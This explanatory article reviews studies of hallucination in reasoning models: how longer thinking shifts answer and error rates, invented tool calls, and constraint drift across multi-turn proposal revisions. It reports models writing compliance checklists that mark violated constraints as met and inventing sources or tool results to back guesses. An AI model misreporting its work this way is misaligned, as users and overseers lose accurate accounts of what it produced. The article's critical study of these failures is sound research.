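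## Longer thinking on factual questions

A graph colouring prompt contains everything a model needs to solve the problem, so extra reasoning can help. But if a user asks a factual question, such as what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, the model can't deduce the answer from the prompt. Without a search tool, it has to recall the date or say that it doesn't know.

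In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The order was the same on SimpleQA, a set of short questions on many subjects:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
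| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The "neither" rows come from subtraction, which assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions. On that reading, o3 gave about 29 more answers per hundred PersonQA questions than o1 did, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI also noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and said the cause needed more research. A larger share of o3's answers was wrong (36% against 25%), but o3 need not have been worse at any particular question, because the questions o1 left unanswered were probably harder than average.

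These figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning length because all three models reason before they answer, OpenAI did not publish the length of their traces, and the models differ in size and training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but any comparison of separately trained models has the same weakness. The training method alone may change the result. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 pairs of models on two sets of factual questions. All four reasoning models that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) improved on both sets. The three that had only reinforcement learning got worse on one of them.

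### The same model with more time to think

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), who had all worked on the biography length experiment, avoided this problem in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* by varying the thinking time within each model. They tested 14 reasoning models without search on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly look up, while the FRAMES questions require combining several facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?").

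They controlled the length of the reasoning in three ways, depending on the model:

- an effort setting, such as low, medium or high;
- a budget of thinking tokens, from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini 2.5 and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude Sonnet 4;
- adding the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model tried to stop.

Most of the models were prompted to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 80% of questions under this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two. A model judge marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its labels differed from human labels in 2 of 300 cases. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly.

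More thinking improved accuracy only slightly. The reasoning traces of o4-mini grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as its thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smallest budgets cut its reasoning off halfway.

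Hallucination rates moved more, and in both directions. These are the changes on SimpleQA for the seven models with a clear trend:

| Model | What changed | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | low to high effort (300 to 3,300 tokens) | over +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger token budget | over +5 |
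| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "Wait" added (530 to 1,580 tokens) | over −12 |

The other seven showed no consistent trend. None of the 14 is a current model.

### More answers or worse answers

A model can hallucinate more often without losing any of its correct answers. Suppose it answers the same 100 questions after short and long thinking:

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
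|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 25 |
| "I don't know" | 45 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 25% |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 27% | 38% |

Accuracy is flat, yet the model gives ten more wrong answers. All ten could be on questions it had previously declined, with every other response unchanged. In general,

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\text{answer rate}\times\text{share of answers that are wrong},$$

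which here is 55% × 27% = 15% after short thinking and 65% × 38% = 25% after long thinking. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would miss the difference.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong only after longer thinking and looked up its earlier responses. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had abstained on 95.0% of these questions. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less at high effort, and when it stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly only 6.9% of the time.

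The 95.0% is less striking given that a model with few correct answers has few that can become wrong. Suppose a model gets 5 questions in 100 right and abstains on 60. If longer thinking turned a third of each group into wrong answers, 92% of the new errors would come from abstentions. The net result is not in doubt, however, because if accuracy stays the same, any rise in wrong answers must equal the fall in abstentions.

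The researchers also compared six models with thinking off and with a small amount of it. Their SimpleQA results make it possible to work out how often each model answered and how often those answers were wrong:

| Model | Correct, off → on | Hallucinated, off → on | Answered, off → on | Wrong among answers, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 56% | **55% → 26%** |
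| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 63% | **85% → 65%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 42% → 71% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 61% → 72% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 81% → 33% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 53% → 37% | 92% → 91% |

For the last four models, the share of answers that were wrong changed by about 5 points or less, while the hallucination rate changed by 9 to 47 points. The changes in their hallucination rates therefore mostly reflect how often they answered. The two GPT-5 models' answers did become more reliable.

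GPT-5's hallucination rate was 24.5% with no thinking, 14.9% at low effort and about 24% at high effort. A little thinking reduced hallucination on this measure, but a lot of thinking undid nearly all of the improvement, so the effect depended on the amount of thinking.

The wording of the prompt affected the hallucination rate more than the length of the thinking trace did. When the prompt no longer invited the model to say "I don't know", Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate with thinking on rose from 30% to over 90%. Niimi's journal-only prompt also gave models no option to say they didn't know, because it required them to fill in every field.

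### From a guess to an answer

The question about Mylopoulos comes from SimpleQA. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it began with 2008, tried 2004 and then settled on 2005, its final answer. It then "recalled" a 2005 announcement, an entry on his CV and a list on the AAAI website, none of which it could consult. The correct year is 1993, which the model had ruled out early in the trace by stating that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001.

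Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias because the later text supports an early guess with invented details. As further evidence, they report that wrong final answers first appear proportionally earlier in longer traces. On SimpleQA, the first appearance moved from 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort to 17.2% at high effort. But the traces had also grown more than eightfold, so the wrong answer probably appeared later when counted in tokens. For example, if a trace grew from 100 to 800 tokens, the first appearance would move from about token 46 to token 138.

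Extra computation can reduce hallucination. The researchers also had models answer each question up to 15 times in separate traces and took the majority answer. Hallucination fell in all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because the models abstained more. Separate short traces can disagree because a guess in one is not input to the others, whereas a guess in a single long trace becomes part of the input for everything after it.

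### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from longer thinking on obscure facts. Let $A$ be the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response. Write $I(X;Y\mid c)$ for the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. A model without outside sources generates its whole trace from $\hat p$, so

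$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c).$$

The response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model already had. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, it follows that

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{answer rate}-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

Take a birthday that the model never saw in training. There are 365 possible dates and the model has no information, so the fraction is log 2 / log 365, or about 12%. If the model answers 60% of such questions, at least 48% of its responses must be hallucinations. (The bound is loose. Pure guessing would be right about once in 365 attempts.)

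This limits accuracy only where the model lacks the information. The experiments also found that longer thinking makes a model answer more often, but that does not follow from this limit. Longer thinking can still improve accuracy when a model knows something it fails to use, or when it can look things up. On 200 hard research questions, more effort with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucination from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucination by over 10 percentage points.

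### Thinking can bring back a known fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how much models know but fail to recall immediately. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. They had each model answer every question many times and estimated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, for $k$ up to 100.

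Reasoning raised pass@$k$ for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. This is evidence that the models had stored facts they could almost never produce without reasoning. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, so breaking a problem into steps cannot explain most of the gain.

To find out why reasoning improved accuracy, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the accuracy of single answers was 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with the meaningless trace and 27.9% with real traces. On EntityQuestions, it was 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%, respectively. Repeating the sentence helped more than using it once, so the extra tokens themselves gave the model useful computation.

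On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 tokens of repeated text, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Reasoning about images shows a similar rise and fall. This is one of the cleanest available tests of trace length because the added text contains no claims that could be wrong.

The content of real traces helped too. The researchers extracted the related facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@$k$. For example, with reasoning off, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it was given a list of the first nine.

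Recalled facts can also be false. The researchers checked every fact in the traces with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web, and compared traces whose facts were all true with traces containing at least one false fact:

| Correct final answers | All facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Question difficulty could produce this correlation. A model with little information about an obscure politician tends to get both the background and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other.

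Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate after false facts against its rate after true ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions; a slope of 1 with no offset would mean no difference. They conclude that false facts make a wrong answer more likely even after controlling for question difficulty.

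That comparison is better, but a slope below 1 is weak evidence. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The average difference between the two rates would be more informative. Longer traces also contain more facts, so they have more chances to include a false one. And a model already heading for a wrong answer may invent facts to fit it, as gpt-oss-20b seems to have done with Mylopoulos. Establishing whether false facts cause wrong answers would require inserting them into otherwise identical traces.

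In a simulation, keeping only traces whose facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, a system that can search the web to check every fact in a trace could also search for the answer directly.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that turning thinking on made Gemini 2.5 Flash both more accurate and more prone to hallucinate. Pass@$k$ counts a question as solved even if only one answer in a hundred is right, and wrong answers don't lower the score.

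Thinking can also make some right answers wrong even when it improves overall accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For the 8B model, thinking changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 4 percentage points. For the 32B model, the figures were 10.22% and 6.27%.

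Wang and colleagues use the term "thinking-induced hallucinations" for answers that changed from correct to incorrect with thinking. Some of these answers would probably have changed between two runs in the same mode, because models choose tokens partly at random. They also score answers only as correct or not, so a switch from a correct answer to "I don't know" would count as a hallucination.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

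In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents respond when they lack the tool needed to look up a fact. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that only those tools could fulfil, such as asking for the current time in Park Forest Village. The model had no tools in one task and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was always to say that the request was impossible. A model judge counted invented tools, invented results and misuse of the irrelevant tool as hallucinations.

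The main experiment trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools by reinforcement learning, with and without a reasoning step before each action. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same:

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on real tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
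| Trained with reasoning | **90.2%** | **100.0%** | **0.45** |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of o3 with o1, because only one part of the training differed. But the version with reasoning also learned the tool tasks far better, so its tendency to call tools could instead come from learning more from that training. The researchers saved the model at regular intervals, so they could compare versions with equal scores on real tasks.

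Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised the hallucination rates. Switching thinking on had smaller effects. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests out of 296, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool, the 8B model's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but the 32B model's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

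In the abstract published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Yin and colleagues say they "demonstrate a causal relationship" between stronger reasoning and invented tools. Another version of the paper calls the reasoning step the factor most closely associated with the increase, a more cautious wording that fits the evidence better. None of the experiments varied the length of the reasoning trace, so they provide little evidence on whether a longer trace would do more harm than a short one.

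As with the unanswerable questions about documents, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything. Telling the model to use only the tools provided in the prompt barely lowered the no-tool rate, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on real tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful, but they tested only two methods on one 7-billion-parameter model, which is limited evidence for such a general claim.

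### A matched test of the trade-off

The October 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues sets out what a study would need to show to establish that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability that some intervention causes, and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, with higher values better for both. The joint adverse effect is

$$\mathcal D=\mathbf 1\left[\Delta R>\delta_R\ \wedge\ \Delta F<-\delta_F\right].$$

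$\mathcal D$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The margins $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that matter, and researchers must choose them in advance. Suppose both are 2 points. If high effort raises a model's mathematics score from 60 to 66 and lowers its factual score from 50 to 45, $\mathcal D$ is 1. If the factual score falls only to 49, $\mathcal D$ is 0.

The test also requires matched conditions. An experiment on thinking time must use the same trained model and vary only the thinking time, while an experiment on training must start from the same base model and control the other training choices. In either case, the conditions being compared must use the same questions and the same evaluator. The joint confidence region for the two changes must also lie entirely beyond both margins.

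Yu and colleagues applied these criteria to 58 sources, 34 from their own collection and 24 from a further search. None met them, and none did even when the reviewers dropped the requirements for margins and uncertainty. The reasons differ from study to study:

- Zhao and colleagues held the model fixed but counted reasoning tokens without separately measuring reasoning ability, and changes in willingness to answer affected the results.
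- Gekhman and colleagues sorted traces by the false facts they happened to contain and did not insert any.
- Wang and colleagues had no separate measure of reasoning ability, and their two modes also differed in prompts and sampling settings.

According to the survey, failing the test "does not establish absence of harm", and the thinking-time results show why. GPT-5 mini gave over 15 more wrong answers per hundred SimpleQA questions at high effort than at low. That harms anyone using it for such questions, whether or not its reasoning improved elsewhere. The test is for a trade-off between two abilities, so it can come back negative even if longer thinking often leads to more wrong answers. Running one model at two effort levels on a mathematics test and a factual one, with abstentions reported separately, would supply most of the missing evidence.

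Yu and colleagues also grade the evidence for possible mechanisms. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in longer traces as "limited or mixed", because a longer trace gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them, as sometimes happened with invented edges in graph colouring. Accumulating claims cannot be the only way long traces do harm, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse after thousands of tokens of "Let me think." A decisive experiment on accumulation would start from a fixed trace, vary the number of unchecked claims, the amount of checking and the stopping point, and count corrections as well as new errors. They consider the evidence stronger for the hypothesis that training rewards favour answering over abstaining.

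## Research proposals revised over several turns: constraints remembered but not kept

Each turn of a conversation adds both text and a new instruction. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, separated the two by starting conversations from the same research briefs, then requesting improvements in some and sending only the word "Continue" in others. The benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 briefs in fields from astrophysics to urban planning. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints (such as a budget or a minimum sample size) and three to five banned moves (additions the study must not include).

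A proposal that exceeds its budget breaks a constraint, but it counts as a hallucination only under the wider definition, which includes any departure from the user's instructions.

### The restatement probe

Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered each brief twice in each of four conditions, which gave 2,116 usable runs:

- one turn, in which the model writes the final proposal at once;
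- six neutral turns, with "Continue." between the first draft and the final proposal;
- six turns under pressure, in which the user asks for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story;
- the same pressure with two added checkpoints, where the model has to reflect on the brief.

In every condition, the system prompt included instructions to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint and to end each answer with a checklist of constraints.

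A model judge scored how well the final proposal kept to the hard constraints. A score of 4 means the proposal met all of them, 3 means it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 2 means it clearly violated one. Further violations lower the score to 1 or 0.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. The answer never entered the original conversation, so it could not serve as a reminder. The knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressured runs that score below 4 even though the model reproduced at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves when last asked. The name overstates what the rate measures, because a proposal that scores 3 can count towards it without violating anything outright.

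In one run, the brief was for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks, and it excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum at 1,000 in its first proposal and kept it there to the end, with a checklist that marked the rule as met. When probed after turn 5, the model restated every constraint correctly, including the 10,000-resident minimum.

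Kruthof uses this run to illustrate the gap between recall and adherence, but it poorly illustrates the effect of pressure because the mistake appeared before the user asked for any change. The figure was also given as 1,000 in the probes after turns 2 and 4, which still passed the 80% threshold with eight of nine items right. The checklist is a hallucination even under the narrower definition, because it misreports the brief.

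### More turns or more pressure

Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the one-turn and pressured runs. In the other two conditions, GPT-5.4 scored Claude Sonnet's runs and Opus scored the rest. GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge, so the published averages, in the first row below, are not fully comparable. The second row, calculated from the results for each model, uses the same judge for a given model in all four conditions:

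| | One turn | Neutral turns | Pressure | Pressure with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adherence, as published | 3.77 | 3.66 | 3.45 | 3.46 |
| Mean adherence, same judge for each model | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.33 | 3.46 |
| Mean adherence, human raters | 3.69 | 3.00 | 2.59 | 2.82 |
| Runs in which humans found a violation | 7.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% | 35.7% |

The apparent drop after neutral turns disappears when the compared scores come from the same judges. In the model judges' scores, five extra neutral turns did not lower adherence on average, while five turns that asked for improvements lowered it by about a third of a point.

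The human ratings are less clear on this point. They show a decline after neutral turns, but they cover only 14 neutral runs. Three of those runs had a violation, compared with two of the 26 one-turn runs. Kruthof notes that "Continue" may also act as mild pressure because it invites the model to elaborate.

### Two judges, two rates

| Knows-but-violates rate | Neutral turns | Pressure, Opus as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge |
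|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | **7.9%** | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% (GPT-5.4 as judge) | 75.0% | **98.7%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges agree that GPT-5.4 did best but disagree on which model did worst. As a judge, GPT-5.4 scored adherence an average of 0.535 points lower than Opus did on the same runs. Half a point changes the rate greatly, because most pressured proposals score 3 or 4 and the rate depends on which of the two they get.

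Pressure lowered the average adherence score by about the same amount with either judge, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. The rates are much harder to interpret, because many proposals fall short even without pressure. The published averages imply that about 22% of one-turn proposals score below 4 with Opus and about 70% with GPT-5.4, compared with about 50% and 82% under pressure. A rate of 96% from GPT-5.4 therefore mostly reflects its stricter scoring.

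Most of the failures are also mild. With Opus as judge, 91% of the knows-but-violates runs score 3. When Opus checked the constraints one at a time, it marked 2.4% of them as stretched or violated in one-turn proposals and 6.5% under pressure. Because a brief has about six hard constraints, many proposals stretch or violate at least one even when the rate per constraint is low.

Human raters were harsher than Opus. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated 110 proposals without knowing the model or the condition, with three ratings for each constraint. On the 486 constraints that the volunteers and the constraint-by-constraint judge both assessed, the volunteers found 27 outright violations and the judge found none. Kruthof had removed the models' closing checklists from the volunteers' copies, but the judge had read them, and their claims of compliance may have influenced it.

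The raters also disagreed with each other. On one set of 55 proposals, they counted 31, 46 and 86 violations. Their ratings support the direction of the effect and suggest that clear violations are more common than Opus's results indicate, but do not establish a precise rate.

### Did the models forget the brief?

The models could still recall the brief, reproducing 97.3% of its items on average in the final probes. This average understates recall, because a token limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. With a higher limit, its recall was 100%. Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window (the most text it can take in).

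But the brief was still in the context when the model answered the probe, so the model only had to copy it. A successful probe shows that the constraints were available, as Kruthof acknowledges, but not how much they influenced the proposal. Du and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3.1 8B could recite a problem perfectly and still fail to solve it. The probe results therefore rule out a missing or unreadable brief, but the brief may still have influenced the writing less than the latest request did.

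The timing also counts against gradual forgetting. When Opus rescored two models' proposals turn by turn, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals scoring below 4 under pressure jumped from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, then rose only to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share hardly changed. Flash-Lite's jump came with the first request for more novelty, and neither model's share jumped after the prompt "Continue".

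Length is another possible explanation, since a longer plan has more parts that could break a given constraint. Among pressured runs, token count did not significantly predict non-compliance, but the estimate is very imprecise. Nearly tripling the tokens multiplied the odds of non-compliance by 4.66, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 47. Comparing pressured proposals with neutral ones is more informative. Pressured proposals scored 0.325 points lower, and 0.337 lower after adjusting for the length of the final proposal, so length does not explain the effect of pressure.

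A likelier cause is that the requests compete with the constraints. Proposals written under pressure contained 14.6 methodological elements on average, compared with 9.7 in one-turn proposals, and each addition takes money, time or participants. In the proposals written under pressure, the judges marked 25.7% of resource limits as stretched or violated, but only 3.6% of prohibitions. This fits the explanation, although the briefs contain only seven resource limits. The test also did not detect that pressure raised the rate of stretched or violated constraints more for some types of constraint than for others.

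### A rule and an unrelated request

If competing requests are the cause, a request unrelated to the constraint should do little harm. Sato tested this in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 (*Repair as Representational Work*, 2026). Each model wrote a small shopping-cart program, then received a rule to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. Next, Sato asked for a function that returns the three most expensive items. Finally, Sato asked for the full program and checked whether it still followed the rule.

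The rule survived in all 15 trials that Sato could judge, including seven in which the model rewrote the whole program to add the function. In a further test, the model was asked to rename and reorganise the code, and the rule survived in all eight trials that could be judged.

Even with no failures, samples this small are compatible with loss rates of up to 18.1% and 31.2%. Sato ran the experiment because people building software with AI had reported that such rules, including this one about currency, stopped being followed. Their projects had many files, and some rules were tens or hundreds of turns old, whereas Sato's rule was given in its own turn and was two turns old at the final check. The trials show that an unrelated request and a full rewrite do not reliably erase a rule, but they do not explain the losses in larger projects.

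Models can also keep following instructions that the user has withdrawn. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, told models to include extra functions in their code and later withdrew one of those rules. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when it had been given two such rules and in 40.3% when it had been given eight. Two stronger models almost never included it. The problem appeared as soon as the user withdrew the rule and did not grow over later turns. A model that simply lost track of older instructions would not behave this way.

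### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing with every turn. They measured how far a model's predictions for the next token differ from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. If $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to token $y$ at turn $t$, the divergence is

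$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Divergence equals 0 when the predictions match. The researchers tested small and mid-sized Llama and Qwen models in two settings. In one, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. Over eight to ten turns, divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising.

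To estimate the stable level, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t.$$

The change is zero on average when $D_t=-a/b$. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back towards this level.

However, a negative slope appears even without such a force. Suppose divergence at each turn is a random draw around an average of 15, unaffected by the turn before. After a draw of 20, the next draw will usually be lower, and after a draw of 10, it will usually be higher. The fitted slope will therefore be about −1 and the estimated level about 15. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05, so its results fit two explanations equally well: the model was about as far from GPT-4.1 at every turn, or it drifted away and then settled.

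Divergence is also an indirect measure of adherence. A model that follows every rule in its own style will still differ from GPT-4.1, so the level of divergence partly reflects ordinary differences between models. Flash-Lite's adherence in DriftBench is more direct evidence of levelling off, since it dropped at turn 2 and then barely changed. But the proposals kept getting more complex, and six turns are too few to show what happens in a long conversation.

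In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with constraints on style and format, such as avoiding pronouns. The user asked a new question at each turn without challenging the constraint. Across 11 models, accuracy on a single constraint fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user set three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Accuracy that does not decline over six neutral turns may therefore still decline over 50.

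When the user replaced the constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Context length alone cannot explain the decline, because the context was longest when the model began following the last new rule. The age of the instruction seems to matter more. But accuracy fell faster after the replacement than it had after the first turn, so the accumulated conversation may still make a rule harder to maintain. When conversations exceeded a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest text, which may have removed some constraints.

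### Reminders

If a constraint loses influence with age, repeating it should help. Dongre and colleagues restated the simulated customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a model judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the estimated stable level of divergence rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

With the checkpoints in DriftBench, Qwen3-235B's knows-but-violates rate was 36.0% instead of 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet's was 86.8% instead of 98.7%, but the checkpoints made little difference to Llama or either Gemini model. Human raters found violations in about as many proposals with checkpoints as without them. Kruthof also had a second model check each draft and warn the first model when the draft appeared to violate a constraint. Of the four models tested this way, only Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 76.3% to 50.0%.

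More specific corrections worked better in a test of personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Instructions that described which behaviours had become too strong or too weak reduced it by 87%. The true benefit of these instructions is probably smaller, because the model writing them saw scores on the same 18 items that the judges used to measure drift.

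A reminder may also work just by interrupting the conversation. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that one short inserted exchange restored a coding assistant's usual manner after a long session, but tests with placebo messages suggested that part of the effect was a general reset. Neither Dongre and colleagues nor Kruthof included a placebo, so their results cannot separate the effect of a reminder's content from the effect of the interruption.

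DriftBench's system prompt required a checklist at the end of each answer, which reminded the model of the constraints at every turn but did not work as a check on whether it kept them. Kruthof looked at 282 cases in which a judge had marked a constraint as stretched or violated. The final checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of them and marked it as met in 223, sometimes with a hedge, but never reported a breach. Where the constraint was clearly broken, marking it as met is a false statement about the proposal, and so also a hallucination under the narrower definition, though many of the cases are too ambiguous to call.

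## When a model's earlier errors cause later ones

In the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the minimum county population wrong in its first proposal and kept the wrong figure to the end. The model may have copied the figure from draft to draft, or it may have made the same mistake independently in each draft. Researchers can't tell which from the drafts alone, but they can find out by changing the earlier text and seeing what the model writes next.

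### The exponential argument

The best-known argument about errors in long outputs comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023 under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it.) Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides give the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct, assuming independent errors, as

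$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

Even if $e$ is 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 tokens is correct 0.7% of the time. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce $e$, but thinks only non-autoregressive models could avoid the problem.

The exponential error-compounding argument applies the constant-rate arithmetic to tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems fit its assumptions that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never recovers from an error.

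If errors cluster, they are not independent, and the formula's estimate is too pessimistic. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The error rate isn't constant either. Completing "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", Sawtell-Rickson's example, carries little risk, while supplying an obscure date carries a lot, so a long answer may contain only a few risky choices. The rate can also change with position. In GPT-4o's biographies it seemed to rise after the first 100 words, which would make the chance of a flawless text fall faster than the opening suggests. If the rate instead fell quickly enough, that chance would never approach zero. With an error probability of $1/(t+1)^2$ at token $t$, the chance of a flawless text would stay above 50% at any length.

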